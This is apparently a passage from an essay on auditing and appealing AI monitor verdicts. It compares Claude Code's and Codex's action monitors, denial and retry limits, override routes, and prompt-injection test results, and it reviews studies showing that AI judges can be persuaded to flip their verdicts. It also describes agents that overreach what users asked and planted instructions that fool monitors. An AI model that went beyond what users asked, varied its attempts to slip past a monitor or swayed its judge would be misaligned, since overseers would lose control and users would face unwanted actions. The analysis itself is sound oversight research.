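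The side study has serious weaknesses, which the paper discloses. Its automatic scorer matched a human's scoring on only 35 of 50 replies, or 70%, when the plan had required 95%. Most of the disagreements were about whether a reply had named the wrong clause or given the wrong reason, which is close to the distinction the result depends on. Human reviewers also disagreed with the answer key on the outcome of 18 of 60 cases, which the researchers then dropped.

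The paper's main study, which used internet standards with a reliable answer key, found almost no such drop. With both documents in view, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 faults by either count, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, and Claude Opus 4.5's count fell from 38 to 37. The stated reasons mattered more for false alarms. Claude objected to 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer document, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date. An operator should therefore score its own monitor by both counts, since a count of flags alone can overstate how often a weak monitor identifies the real problem and can give a misleading picture of a strong monitor's errors.

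Zhang and colleagues, whose work on separate calls for each criterion was described earlier, also audited whether a judge's written critique supported its verdict. A second model read the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict. The critique had to support every part of the criterion for a "yes", but only had to identify one missing or contradicted part for a "no".

Critiques matched verdicts more often when the judge wrote the verdict first, in seven of eight settings. But a critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, so a judge can score well on this audit by being good at rationalising. Putting the verdict first also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, so the order may affect the verdicts themselves. The audit can find records that contradict themselves, but a record that passes may still leave out the real cause of the verdict.

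### Whether the verdict survives a rerun

If the monitor gives different verdicts on the same inputs, its verdicts depend partly on chance, and no stated reason can fully explain them. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

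In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on one cloud platform, with the model version held constant. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. An average flip rate can therefore hide close cases where the verdict is nearly random, which are the cases people are most likely to contest.

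The instability may come from the way cloud services process many requests together, though Ayyagari did not test this. In the solar study, the researchers reran one model on the same machine and got identical findings on all 378 items. A company that runs its own monitor may be able to reproduce a verdict exactly, but one that rents a model shouldn't assume it can.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 models and three examiners mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Everyone broadly agreed on the ten answers where the marking rules settled the question. On the other five, the rules did not cover a correct conclusion that left out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Most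 of the models marked in or near the higher range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading.

The definition of an "old" branch is similarly unsettled, so a user with an unusual but legitimate reading could lose every rerun, even if the company tried 26 different monitors.

### Testing a reason by changing the inputs

Rerunning the monitor on altered inputs can test whether a stated reason caused the verdict. The reviewer should first run the original inputs many times to learn how much the verdict varies without any edit. Suppose the monitor blocks a borderline command in 60% of runs. One original run and one edited run will then give different verdicts 48% of the time even if the edit has no effect (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority verdict of five runs would still be "allow" 32% of the time. With 20 runs of each version, a fall from 12 blocks to 4 would be much better evidence that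 the edit had an effect, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

The first test is to remove the cited evidence. Suppose the monitor cites a line in the branch list showing that a colleague changed one branch yesterday. The reviewer replaces that line with neutral text of about the same length and reruns the monitor. If it blocks the deletion as often as before, the line was not necessary for the verdict. The line may still have contributed, because the other evidence could be enough to cause a block on its own. The reviewer can check this by keeping the line and removing the other evidence against the deletion. The same method can reveal causes the monitor never cited, such as the warning comment in the repository, if the reviewer thinks to test them.

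When the stated reason is that something is missing, there is nothing to remove, so the reviewer adds only the missing fact. If the stated problem is that the user didn't say which branches she meant, the reviewer changes "clean up old branches" to "clean up old remote branches". The reviewer also writes a second version with an irrelevant change, such as "tidy up old branches". If the stated reason is the real one, the first edit should reduce the number of blocks and the second should not.

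Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must pass both halves of this test. Judges that were reliably unmoved by irrelevant edits averaged 0.945 on that half, but only 0.319 on responding to small relevant edits. A monitor that keeps its verdict through both edits may therefore look steady even though its verdict doesn't depend on the fact it cites.

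When a monitor judges an action against several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, a reviewer can reverse one of the findings, for example by changing "outside what the user authorised" from "yes" to "no". She then gives the edited findings back to the monitor and asks for the verdict again. If the monitor still blocks the action, and none of the remaining findings justifies a block under its rules, the findings did not determine the verdict.

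These tests can refute a stated reason more easily than they can confirm it. According to *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether models' stated reasoning governs their answers, no measure can perfectly separate faithful reasoning from after-the-fact rationalisation, because nobody can observe the true reasoning. Any edit may also change something the reviewer didn't mean to change, such as the tone of the request.

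### Computing the verdict from the findings

The company can avoid one of these problems by having a program apply the rubric formula to the model's findings, which guarantees that the findings produce the verdict. The program can also list every smallest set of findings, whether one or several, whose reversal would change the verdict, because ten yes-or-no criteria have only 1,024 combinations to try. The user then doesn't have to rely on a model's advice.

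The formula doesn't make the findings true or faithful. Suppose a file contains a planted note that the security team has definitely not approved any deletions. The note leads the model to answer "yes" to "outside what the user authorised", and the program correctly calculates a score of 0.83 from a finding that has the wrong cause. A model that sees all the criteria and the threshold could also decide on a block first and then give whatever answers produce it.

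Scoring each criterion in a separate call and fixing the evidence notes before scoring both make that kind of working backwards harder. Neither removes the planted note, which could affect every call that reads it, so the reviewer still has to apply the removal and editing tests to the disputed finding. This is easier than testing an overall verdict, because a single finding depends on fewer facts. Comparing the original, an edited version and a control takes 60 calls at 20 runs each, which is practical for a contested finding but not for every action. The company also has to run the tests while the model is still available. Ayyagari had planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew it during the study.

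## How a blocked agent can answer its monitor

Rerunning a monitor dozens of times suits a dispute that can wait, but an agent whose command has just been blocked has to decide within seconds what to do instead, usually before any person knows about the block. Its options depend on the software around it, and two widely used programming agents handle this differently. Anthropic released Claude Code's monitor, called auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI added to its own agent, Codex, a month later.

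### Why the companies replaced human approval

Both companies wanted to reduce approval fatigue, which sets in when people see so many permission prompts that they stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most single actions are harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified.

Inattention probably explains some of the rest. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the monitor caught 89%. The testers did not know which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

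The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Still, they had refused only six of the 116 commands the monitor allowed, so asking them about all 116 would have caught very few of the monitor's mistakes.

People also find ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with the monitor in place.

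### What each monitor reads

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without review, and sends most other actions to the monitor. As first released, the monitor read only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and reasoning so that the agent can't persuade the monitor, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved an action earlier. It also removes the results of commands, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions.

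In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that also read the agent's messages and the results did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. A monitor that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison.

The monitor loses evidence about where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In the branch case, an agent that had confirmed the team merged all three branches would look the same as one that had guessed.

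OpenAI's monitor for Codex receives much more information. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and the monitor reviews requests to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the monitor receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the relevant commands with their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

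In the branch case, OpenAI's monitor could read the list of branches and check whether the team had merged them. Kumar and colleagues found that judges do far better when they have the source text, which suggests that this access is valuable. But the monitor also reads the agent's account of why the deletion is fine and any instructions planted in the results. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people and programs trying to break the system misled the monitor into approving commands that the user had not approved.

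Leaving the agent's hidden reasoning out of what the monitor sees removes one more text that could sway it. But an agent with a bad intention could make a request that looks innocent, and its reasoning may be the only place where the intention shows. Both companies therefore recommend monitoring the reasoning separately, in addition to these checks on actions.

Since the launch, Anthropic has given the monitor some of the missing evidence while still withholding the agent's words. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before a command that would discard uncommitted work, and shows the monitor whether such work exists. The monitor also reads the project's standing instructions, and an operator's program can attach facts to the result of a command. A company could use that feature to show the monitor which branches its team has merged. This looks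 like the better compromise because the trustworthiness of evidence depends on who produced it, and a merge status from Git is safer to rely on than the same claim from the agent.

Keeping the agent's words out of the monitor's input is harder when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction in place of a user message, so the request looks as if the user authorised it. Claude Code's monitor therefore reviews the instruction when the first agent issues it, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user said.

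### What the agent may do after a denial

When Claude Code blocks a command, it returns the denial to the agent as the command's result. At launch, the agent also received a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says that in most sessions the reason is now only the rule's name. From a label such as "Git Destructive", the agent can tell roughly which rule stopped the branch deletion, but not whether the problem was the vague request or the risk to other people's work, so it doesn't know whether to ask the user which branches she meant or make a backup first.

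Codex gives the agent the monitor's written rationale. It forbids the agent from pursuing the same outcome through a workaround and allows it to continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise, the agent must stop and ask the user. In the branch case, the agent could delete only the branches on her own machine, or list the shared ones and ask her to confirm them.

Anthropic briefly tried a stricter message of its own, telling Claude that a denial covers the outcome and not only the exact command. It released this change in late September and withdrew it on 7 October without giving a reason in its changelog. The stricter reading stops an agent from deleting the same branches with a different command. It also makes a wrong block more harmful, since the agent has to give up a goal it could otherwise have reached another way.

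Both systems limit repeated denials. A turn, in the table, is the work that an agent does in response to one message.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row that reach the limit | 3 | 3 |
| Total denials that reach the limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user gets a permission prompt | The turn ends |
| What happens in an unattended run | The agent carries on without the blocked action | Not applicable, since the monitor only handles requests that would otherwise go to a person |

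If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a given three in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. Three denials in a row therefore usually mean that the agent is persisting with something dangerous or that the monitor is missing relevant information. Anthropic's documentation describes missing context about the user's infrastructure as the usual cause. The limit of 20 blocks is easier to reach by accident. At 0.4%, it takes about 5,000 harmless reviewed actions, and an agent may work for days in one session.

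The limits also restrict how many attempts a misbehaving agent gets. Suppose the monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent. An agent that makes three attempts then gets at least one past it 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), and with 20 attempts, it succeeds 98% of the time. Similar attempts tend to receive the same verdict, so the real figures should be lower. But a limit of 20 gives little protection against an agent whose attempts differ a lot.

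At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the block limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A few wrong blocks therefore no longer end an overnight job, but the change also removes what Anthropic had called the backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want.

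Some refusals involve no judgment, like the formatting errors in Jing and colleagues' experiment. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Claude Code also blocks an action when it can't read the monitor's answer, or when a separate safety check refuses the monitor's own request. Since 22 September, according to the third-party guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the software has denied an action with an explanation after the safety check declines it once, and no longer retries it. These blocks don't appear in the list from which the user can approve a retry, so they are among the more awkward to override even though they have the least reasoning behind them.

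### How a person can override a denial

In Codex, the user types `/approve` and picks from a list of up to ten recent denials. Her approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context. The retry goes back to the monitor with a marker showing that she explicitly approved the action. According to OpenAI, the monitor can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In the branch case, she could approve the command that deletes `login-fix`, `search-test` and `old-api`, but a command that also deleted a fourth branch would need a new approval.

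In one of the two routes Claude Code offers, the user opens a list of blocked actions and marks one for retry, and the software then tells the agent that it may try again. On 30 October, Anthropic changed this list so that the user can't approve a command she can't read in full, including one that doesn't fit in her terminal window. This is a sensible precaution because people readily approve commands they haven't read.

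She can also tell the agent that the action is allowed, since the monitor reads her messages. She has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't approve overwriting a shared branch's history, because it doesn't say which branch. An approval normally covers one action, and the monitor blocks the next one unless she said the permission was standing.

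Her approval doesn't override every rule. Anthropic divides Claude Code's rules into four tiers. Hard denials, such as the ban on sending secrets outside, apply whatever the user says. Soft denials cover destructive actions. An exception written in the settings can lift them, and so can a message in which the user directly and specifically describes the action, but a request as general as "Clean up the repo" can't.

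A developer's own exceptions can also override soft denials that her employer has added. An employer who wants a block to hold despite those exceptions has to use a separate setting that refuses the action before it reaches the monitor. Employers can also automate the response to a denial. *Auto Mode*, another third-party guide, describes a program that runs after each denial and can prompt the agent to retry with a different approach.

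The value of an override depends on how carefully the person granting it reviews the action. In Anthropic's study, testers refused few dangerous commands even early in a session, but those prompts carried no warning that a monitor had objected. A person who has to open a list of denials and select one may review it more carefully. Nobody has published a test of whether people judge better in that situation, although both systems depend on them doing so.

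### How accurate the monitors are

Each company tested its own monitor on its own cases, so the results don't show which monitor is better. Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions, but its false negative rate of 17% comes from only 52, so the true false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The smaller sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

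In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but found no wording that helped more than it harmed.

Claude Code's monitor already reviews its own flags before the agent sees them. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and decides whether to uphold the flag. Even without new evidence, this review clears an estimated 95% of the wrong flags, but it also clears about 11% of the right ones, letting those dangerous actions through.

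OpenAI's main figures come from what it calls an illustrative snapshot of internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The proportions depend on the task and on how tightly a company restricts the sandbox.

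The monitor correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real cases, because the examples differ and invented ones may be more obvious. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the monitor denied 99.3% of synthetic actions caused by planted instructions in three categories, including theft of secrets. It denied 90.2% across all categories, which include destructive deletions, though the researchers often agreed that the actions it allowed weren't serious enough to block.

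OpenAI doesn't publish a false positive rate. The nearest figure comes from a comparison with users' own approvals, in which the monitor approved 99.1% of sampled requests. The monitor may have wrongly denied some of the remaining 0.9%, while others may be dangerous requests that a tired user had approved without careful review.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

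Two outside groups have tested Claude Code's monitor, both working with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions over two weeks. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo retested it partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the strengthened monitor caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result supports the idea that more evidence can improve a monitor even without the agent's explanation, although these attacks are more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes.

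Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which compared the two products as they stood in July. It ran each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of its monitor soon afterwards, which could change the result. The test used the same browser connection for both products, so it left out each company's own browser safeguards.

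Most of that difference came from the agents rather than the monitors. With the checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models (about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720), so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access, and Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of them. The test therefore gives more evidence about Auto-review's ability to stop such attacks than about auto mode's, even though the headline figures favour Anthropic.

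### Whether the agent is contesting anything

An agent that learns why it was blocked can look for another route, but neither system lets it contest the verdict by arguing that the original command was fine. Both direct it towards something safer, and Codex explicitly tells it to stop and ask the user if no safer option exists. That is enough for most wrong blocks, since the agent only has to retry once.

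Claude Code and Codex are partial exceptions. Claude Code blocks a forced deletion when the command refers to its target by a variable and the monitor can't tell what that variable contains. The agent can clear the block by writing out the actual path, which answers the objection with evidence in the command itself, where the monitor will read it. But the new command gets a new verdict, and the first one isn't overturned. In Codex, the monitor receives the agent's visible messages, so a blocked agent can in effect argue its case by explaining itself and asking again, though no rule defines what counts as a good argument.

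Codex's override is the closest thing to an appeal. The monitor reconsiders the same action with the user's approval as new evidence. But only a person can start an override, so an agent that knows about a merge record the monitor overlooked has to persuade the user to act, and the user may be asleep while the agent works.

Relying on recourse alone also hides the monitor's mistakes. In OpenAI's snapshot, four of the seven denials led to a safer route, but the original commands may have been harmless too, and an agent that simply obeys leaves no sign of that. If the company counts only the cases where work stopped as mistakes, it will underestimate how often its monitor is wrong. Appeals would create a record of disputed verdicts, and a person could check a sample of them later, even after the agent had moved on.

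Such an appeal wouldn't have to expose the monitor to the agent's rhetoric again. The agent could submit a short form with the verdict's number, a ground for appeal from a fixed list, and a pointer to the evidence. In the branch case, the ground might be "missing fact" and the pointer might be a request to check whether the three branches are merged. The monitor's own software would run the check, so the monitor would read Git's output and nothing the agent wrote. If the ground is that the user gave permission, the software would fetch her message from the log along with the messages around it.

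A successful appeal by the agent shouldn't release the blocked command by itself. In the earlier example of 400 wrong blocks and 83 right ones, appeals that worked as well as the second stage of Claude Code's monitor would release about 381 harmless actions and nine dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does less than about 41 times the damage of a needless block. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because the second stage has already cleared the easy cases.

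Appeals could instead be used to decide which blocks a person should review. If the check shows that the branches are merged, the software could ask the user whether she meant the shared ones, and show her the command, the rule and the result of the check. The software should write that question rather than the agent, because a user who approves 97% of prompts is at least as easy to persuade as a monitor. Hard denials should not be open to appeal, and each other denial should allow only one, or the agent could use appeals to get around the limits on retries.

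## Appeals by operators, users and outside reviewers

A blocked agent can usually try another command, but a banned user can only appeal. Suppose a company bans a security tester because its monitor misclassified her test of a client's server as an attack. The client had hired her to run the test, but the contract never came up in her sessions, so the monitor had no evidence of it.

### The stages of an appeal

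Her appeal has seven parts, and a failure in any of them can leave her without a lasting correction.

| Part | What the tester needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The sessions at issue, the rule and the deadline | The notice names only a broad category, such as fraud |
| Filing | A form that she can use while locked out | The reviewing body excludes her kind of case |
| Access to the record | The sessions and the monitor's findings | The company can't find them or won't send them |
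| Reviewer | Someone independent who can lift the ban | The reviewer is the same model, or can only give advice |
| Standard of review | A fresh decision on all the evidence | The reviewer asks only whether the ban was reasonable |
| Remedy | Her account, her data and a clean record | The account comes back after the client has left |
| Feedback | A correction to the monitor | The monitor bans her again for the same work |

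If each part works nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, all seven work in only 48% of appeals (0.9⁷).

The standard of review, meaning how far a reviewer defers to the original decision, can decide an appeal. Suppose a company bans accounts when it puts the probability of misuse above 0.9, and a reviewer who has read the user's contract puts it at 0.6. A reviewer who decides the case afresh would lift the ban because 0.6 is below the threshold, while one who reverses only obvious mistakes would leave it in place. Deference makes sense when the original decision-maker saw more than the reviewer, as a trial judge who heard the witnesses did, but an AI monitor has usually seen less.

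An operator, such as the tester's employer, is in a stronger position to appeal than she is. It can keep its own logs of what its agents did, and it can show that the same monitor has banned several of its staff for similar work.

Failures in feedback are harder to notice than failures in the other parts of the appeals process. A company that retrains its monitor only on successful appeals will mostly correct mistakes that affect the kind of people who appeal.

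### Disputes over automated bans in 2026

In March, Meta flagged the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." That same month, Meta said it would give AI more power over both bans and appeals, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned the five accounts in the press reports. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored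 it again.

In November, Google restored a developer's account within a day, after his post about the ban had reached millions of people. It called the ban "a mistake on our part", blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said that his use of its AI products was unrelated. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) adds that Google is expanding text-message verification so that more people can recover accounts themselves. Google also says that users who misuse its AI coding tools normally lose access only to those tools, after a warning. Most people have only the appeal form, but this developer had a viral post and the attention of a Google DeepMind employee.

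Some errors affect thousands of accounts at once. A bug in Discord's safety systems may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans from May onwards (Washenko, 2026, *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*). OpenAI reported that it had resolved a mass suspension of 5 July. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user may have appealed before the wider fix. A reply told that user that accounts still suspended probably need individual review. Users who appealed promptly may therefore have been worse off than those who waited.

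### What reversal rates measure

Anthropic has published counts of bans, appeals and reversals for four six-month periods, in its reports of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
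| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The shares are approximate, since some appeals and reversals probably concern bans from an earlier half-year.

It would be a mistake to read the 3.3% for late 2025 as the share of bans that were wrong. It describes only people who appealed, and it depends on how well the reviewers recognised a wrong ban. Let *a* be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed. If the company never reverses a correct ban, then

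wrong bans = reversals / (*a* × *r*)

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and all succeeded, 1,700 reversals would imply 3,400 wrong bans, or 0.2% of all bans. If only 5% appealed and one in five of those succeeded, the same 1,700 reversals would imply 170,000 wrong bans, or 12%. Anthropic's counts are consistent with both estimates.

The jump in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Bans rose about eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes. A company can also keep its reversal rate low by reviewing appeals carelessly.

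European figures are much higher. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users contested through internal appeals. EU users can also take disputes to independent bodies without going to court. Stieffatre reports that these bodies overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025. From April 2025 to March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which its staff reviewed the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

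Most of those disputes concern single posts, and many come from organisations that choose which cases to bring, so they are weak evidence about bans by AI companies. Account suspensions are more like those bans, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned only 35% of the ones it decided. That figure comes from fewer than 150 decisions, out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, because the platforms rarely sent the content that had led to the suspension and sometimes said they couldn't find it.

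When a platform sends nothing, the body usually decides for the user by default, as it did in 72% of all its decisions. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the reversal rate to 88%, but that figure mostly reflects missing evidence. A default win may also have little effect, since platforms don't have to follow the body's decisions. Decisions took 65 days on average.

### Checking bans that nobody appealed

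To estimate its error rate, a company would have to give independent reviewers a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. Anthropic's counts for early 2026 imply about 11 million such bans. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 and find that 30 were wrong. The true rate is then probably between 2.1% and 4.3%, or about 230,000 to 470,000 people wrongly banned in six months. At 15 minutes a case, the review would take 250 hours, which is little work for a company that handled 398,000 appeals in the same period.

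The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts the company banned, or they may defer to its decision. The company could mix in accounts that it flagged and then cleared. It should also count separately the cases that the record can't settle.

Such a sample would still miss some errors. The tester's sessions look like an attack to anyone who hasn't seen her contract, so a careful reviewer would uphold the ban. The company could ask the sampled users for an explanation, but many would not reply. The review also exposes private conversations to strangers, which is a reason to keep the sample small.

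### When a second AI reviewer helps

Meta claims that its AI tools make fewer mistakes than its staff, but whether AI should also decide appeals depends on whether the AI that reviews a ban makes the same mistakes as the AI that imposed it.

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly condemn a share *e* of innocent accounts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. When the first has condemned an innocent account, the chance that the second does so too is

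*e* + ρ(1 − *e*)

If the second reviewer errs on 5% of innocent accounts and its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, it repeats 5% of the first reviewer's mistakes. It repeats 52.5% of them if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 90.5% if the correlation is 0.9. Its accuracy on innocent accounts is 95% in all three cases, so accuracy alone can't show whether an appeal to it is worth making. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts the dependence between judges' errors among the facts a reader needs to interpret a judge's score.

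Panels of AI judges show the same problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave some AI judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss questions about little-known technologies. In seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. Using seven judges instead of three did not significantly change the final accuracy of any type of panel.

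The judges also tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies, a lone judge gave up a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time. In mixed panels, lone judges corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they gave up right ones. A company that uses AI for appeals should therefore choose a different model from the one that gave the first verdict, withhold that verdict until the new model has decided, and measure how often the two make the same mistake. The new reviewer must also see the tester's contract for any of this to help her.

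### Judges that change their verdicts under pressure

An AI reviewer that listens to the user may drop a correct verdict because she objects. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. The judges rarely changed their choices when asked again, but they reversed 49% of them when a challenge argued for the other answer. Of these reversals, 64% were harmful. Claims that experts disagreed changed the judges' choices more often than reasons did.

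In a control test where the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first choice, however, only 19% of verdicts changed, and the judges moved towards the answer being argued for no more than after a neutral request to reconsider. The challenges seem to have destabilised the verdicts more than they moved the judges towards a particular answer. But an appeal always argues against the existing verdict, so the 49% is the more relevant figure.

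*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer models as judges on 14 tasks, including judging whether content was unsafe or toxic. Claiming once that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 32% of yes-or-no verdicts. An AI system that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies had changed 55% by the tenth turn. On tasks with known answers, 70% of the changes this AI persuader caused were away from the correct answer. This doesn't prove that the judges preferred bad arguments, because a judge that starts out mostly right will lose accuracy even if it changes verdicts at random. The researchers also chose borderline items on purpose. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, scripted challenges changed fewer verdicts, but the AI persuader changed about as many.

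In the same study, the researchers compared the nine models' verdicts on each item before applying any pressure. Individual judges later gave way most on the items where the models had disagreed. A company could use this comparison to predict which verdicts are fragile and send appeals against them to a person.

How the company presents the objection also matters. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then presented a rival answer in three ways. The table shows how often the models switched to it, averaged across all eight.

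| How the rival answer arrived | Switched when originally right | Switched when originally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion: "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |
| A full line of reasoning from the user | 45% | 66% |
| Both answers side by side, for a fresh choice | 31% | 56% |

The fresh comparison was the best at separating good objections from bad ones, so a company should show a new session the appeal and the original finding as two competing accounts, without saying which came first. It should then repeat the comparison with the order swapped. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the recent model MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its choices when the order was reversed.

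### Why new evidence should count and insistence should not

Bayes' rule shows how much an appeal should move a reviewer. For any statement or document *m* that the user submits,

odds that the ban is wrong, after *m* = odds before *m* × P(*m* | wrong ban) / P(*m* | right ban)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often wrongly banned people submit *m* than rightly banned people do.

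Suppose 5% of appeals come from wrongly banned users, so the odds that an appealed ban was wrong are 1 to 19. If 95% of wrongly banned users and 90% of rightly banned users say they did nothing wrong, that claim multiplies the odds by only 1.06 and raises the probability that the ban was wrong from 5% to 5.3%. Now suppose a security tester submits her contract and the reviewer confirms it with the client. If 60% of wrongly banned testers but only 1% of attackers could produce such a contract, this evidence multiplies the original odds by 60 and raises the probability from 5% to 76%.

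The same calculation shows that the models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment would be poor appeal reviewers. If a switch counts as a reversal and 50 of 1,000 appeals are justified, a reviewer given a bare assertion would lift 46 of the 50 wrong bans and 719 of the 950 correct ones, so only 6% of its reversals would be right. With a fresh side-by-side comparison, it would lift 28 wrong bans and about 295 correct ones, and 9% of its reversals would be right. These numbers are only illustrative, because the models were older ones answering quiz questions and their objectors offered arguments rather than new facts. But even the best format can't make up for an appeal that contains nothing to check.

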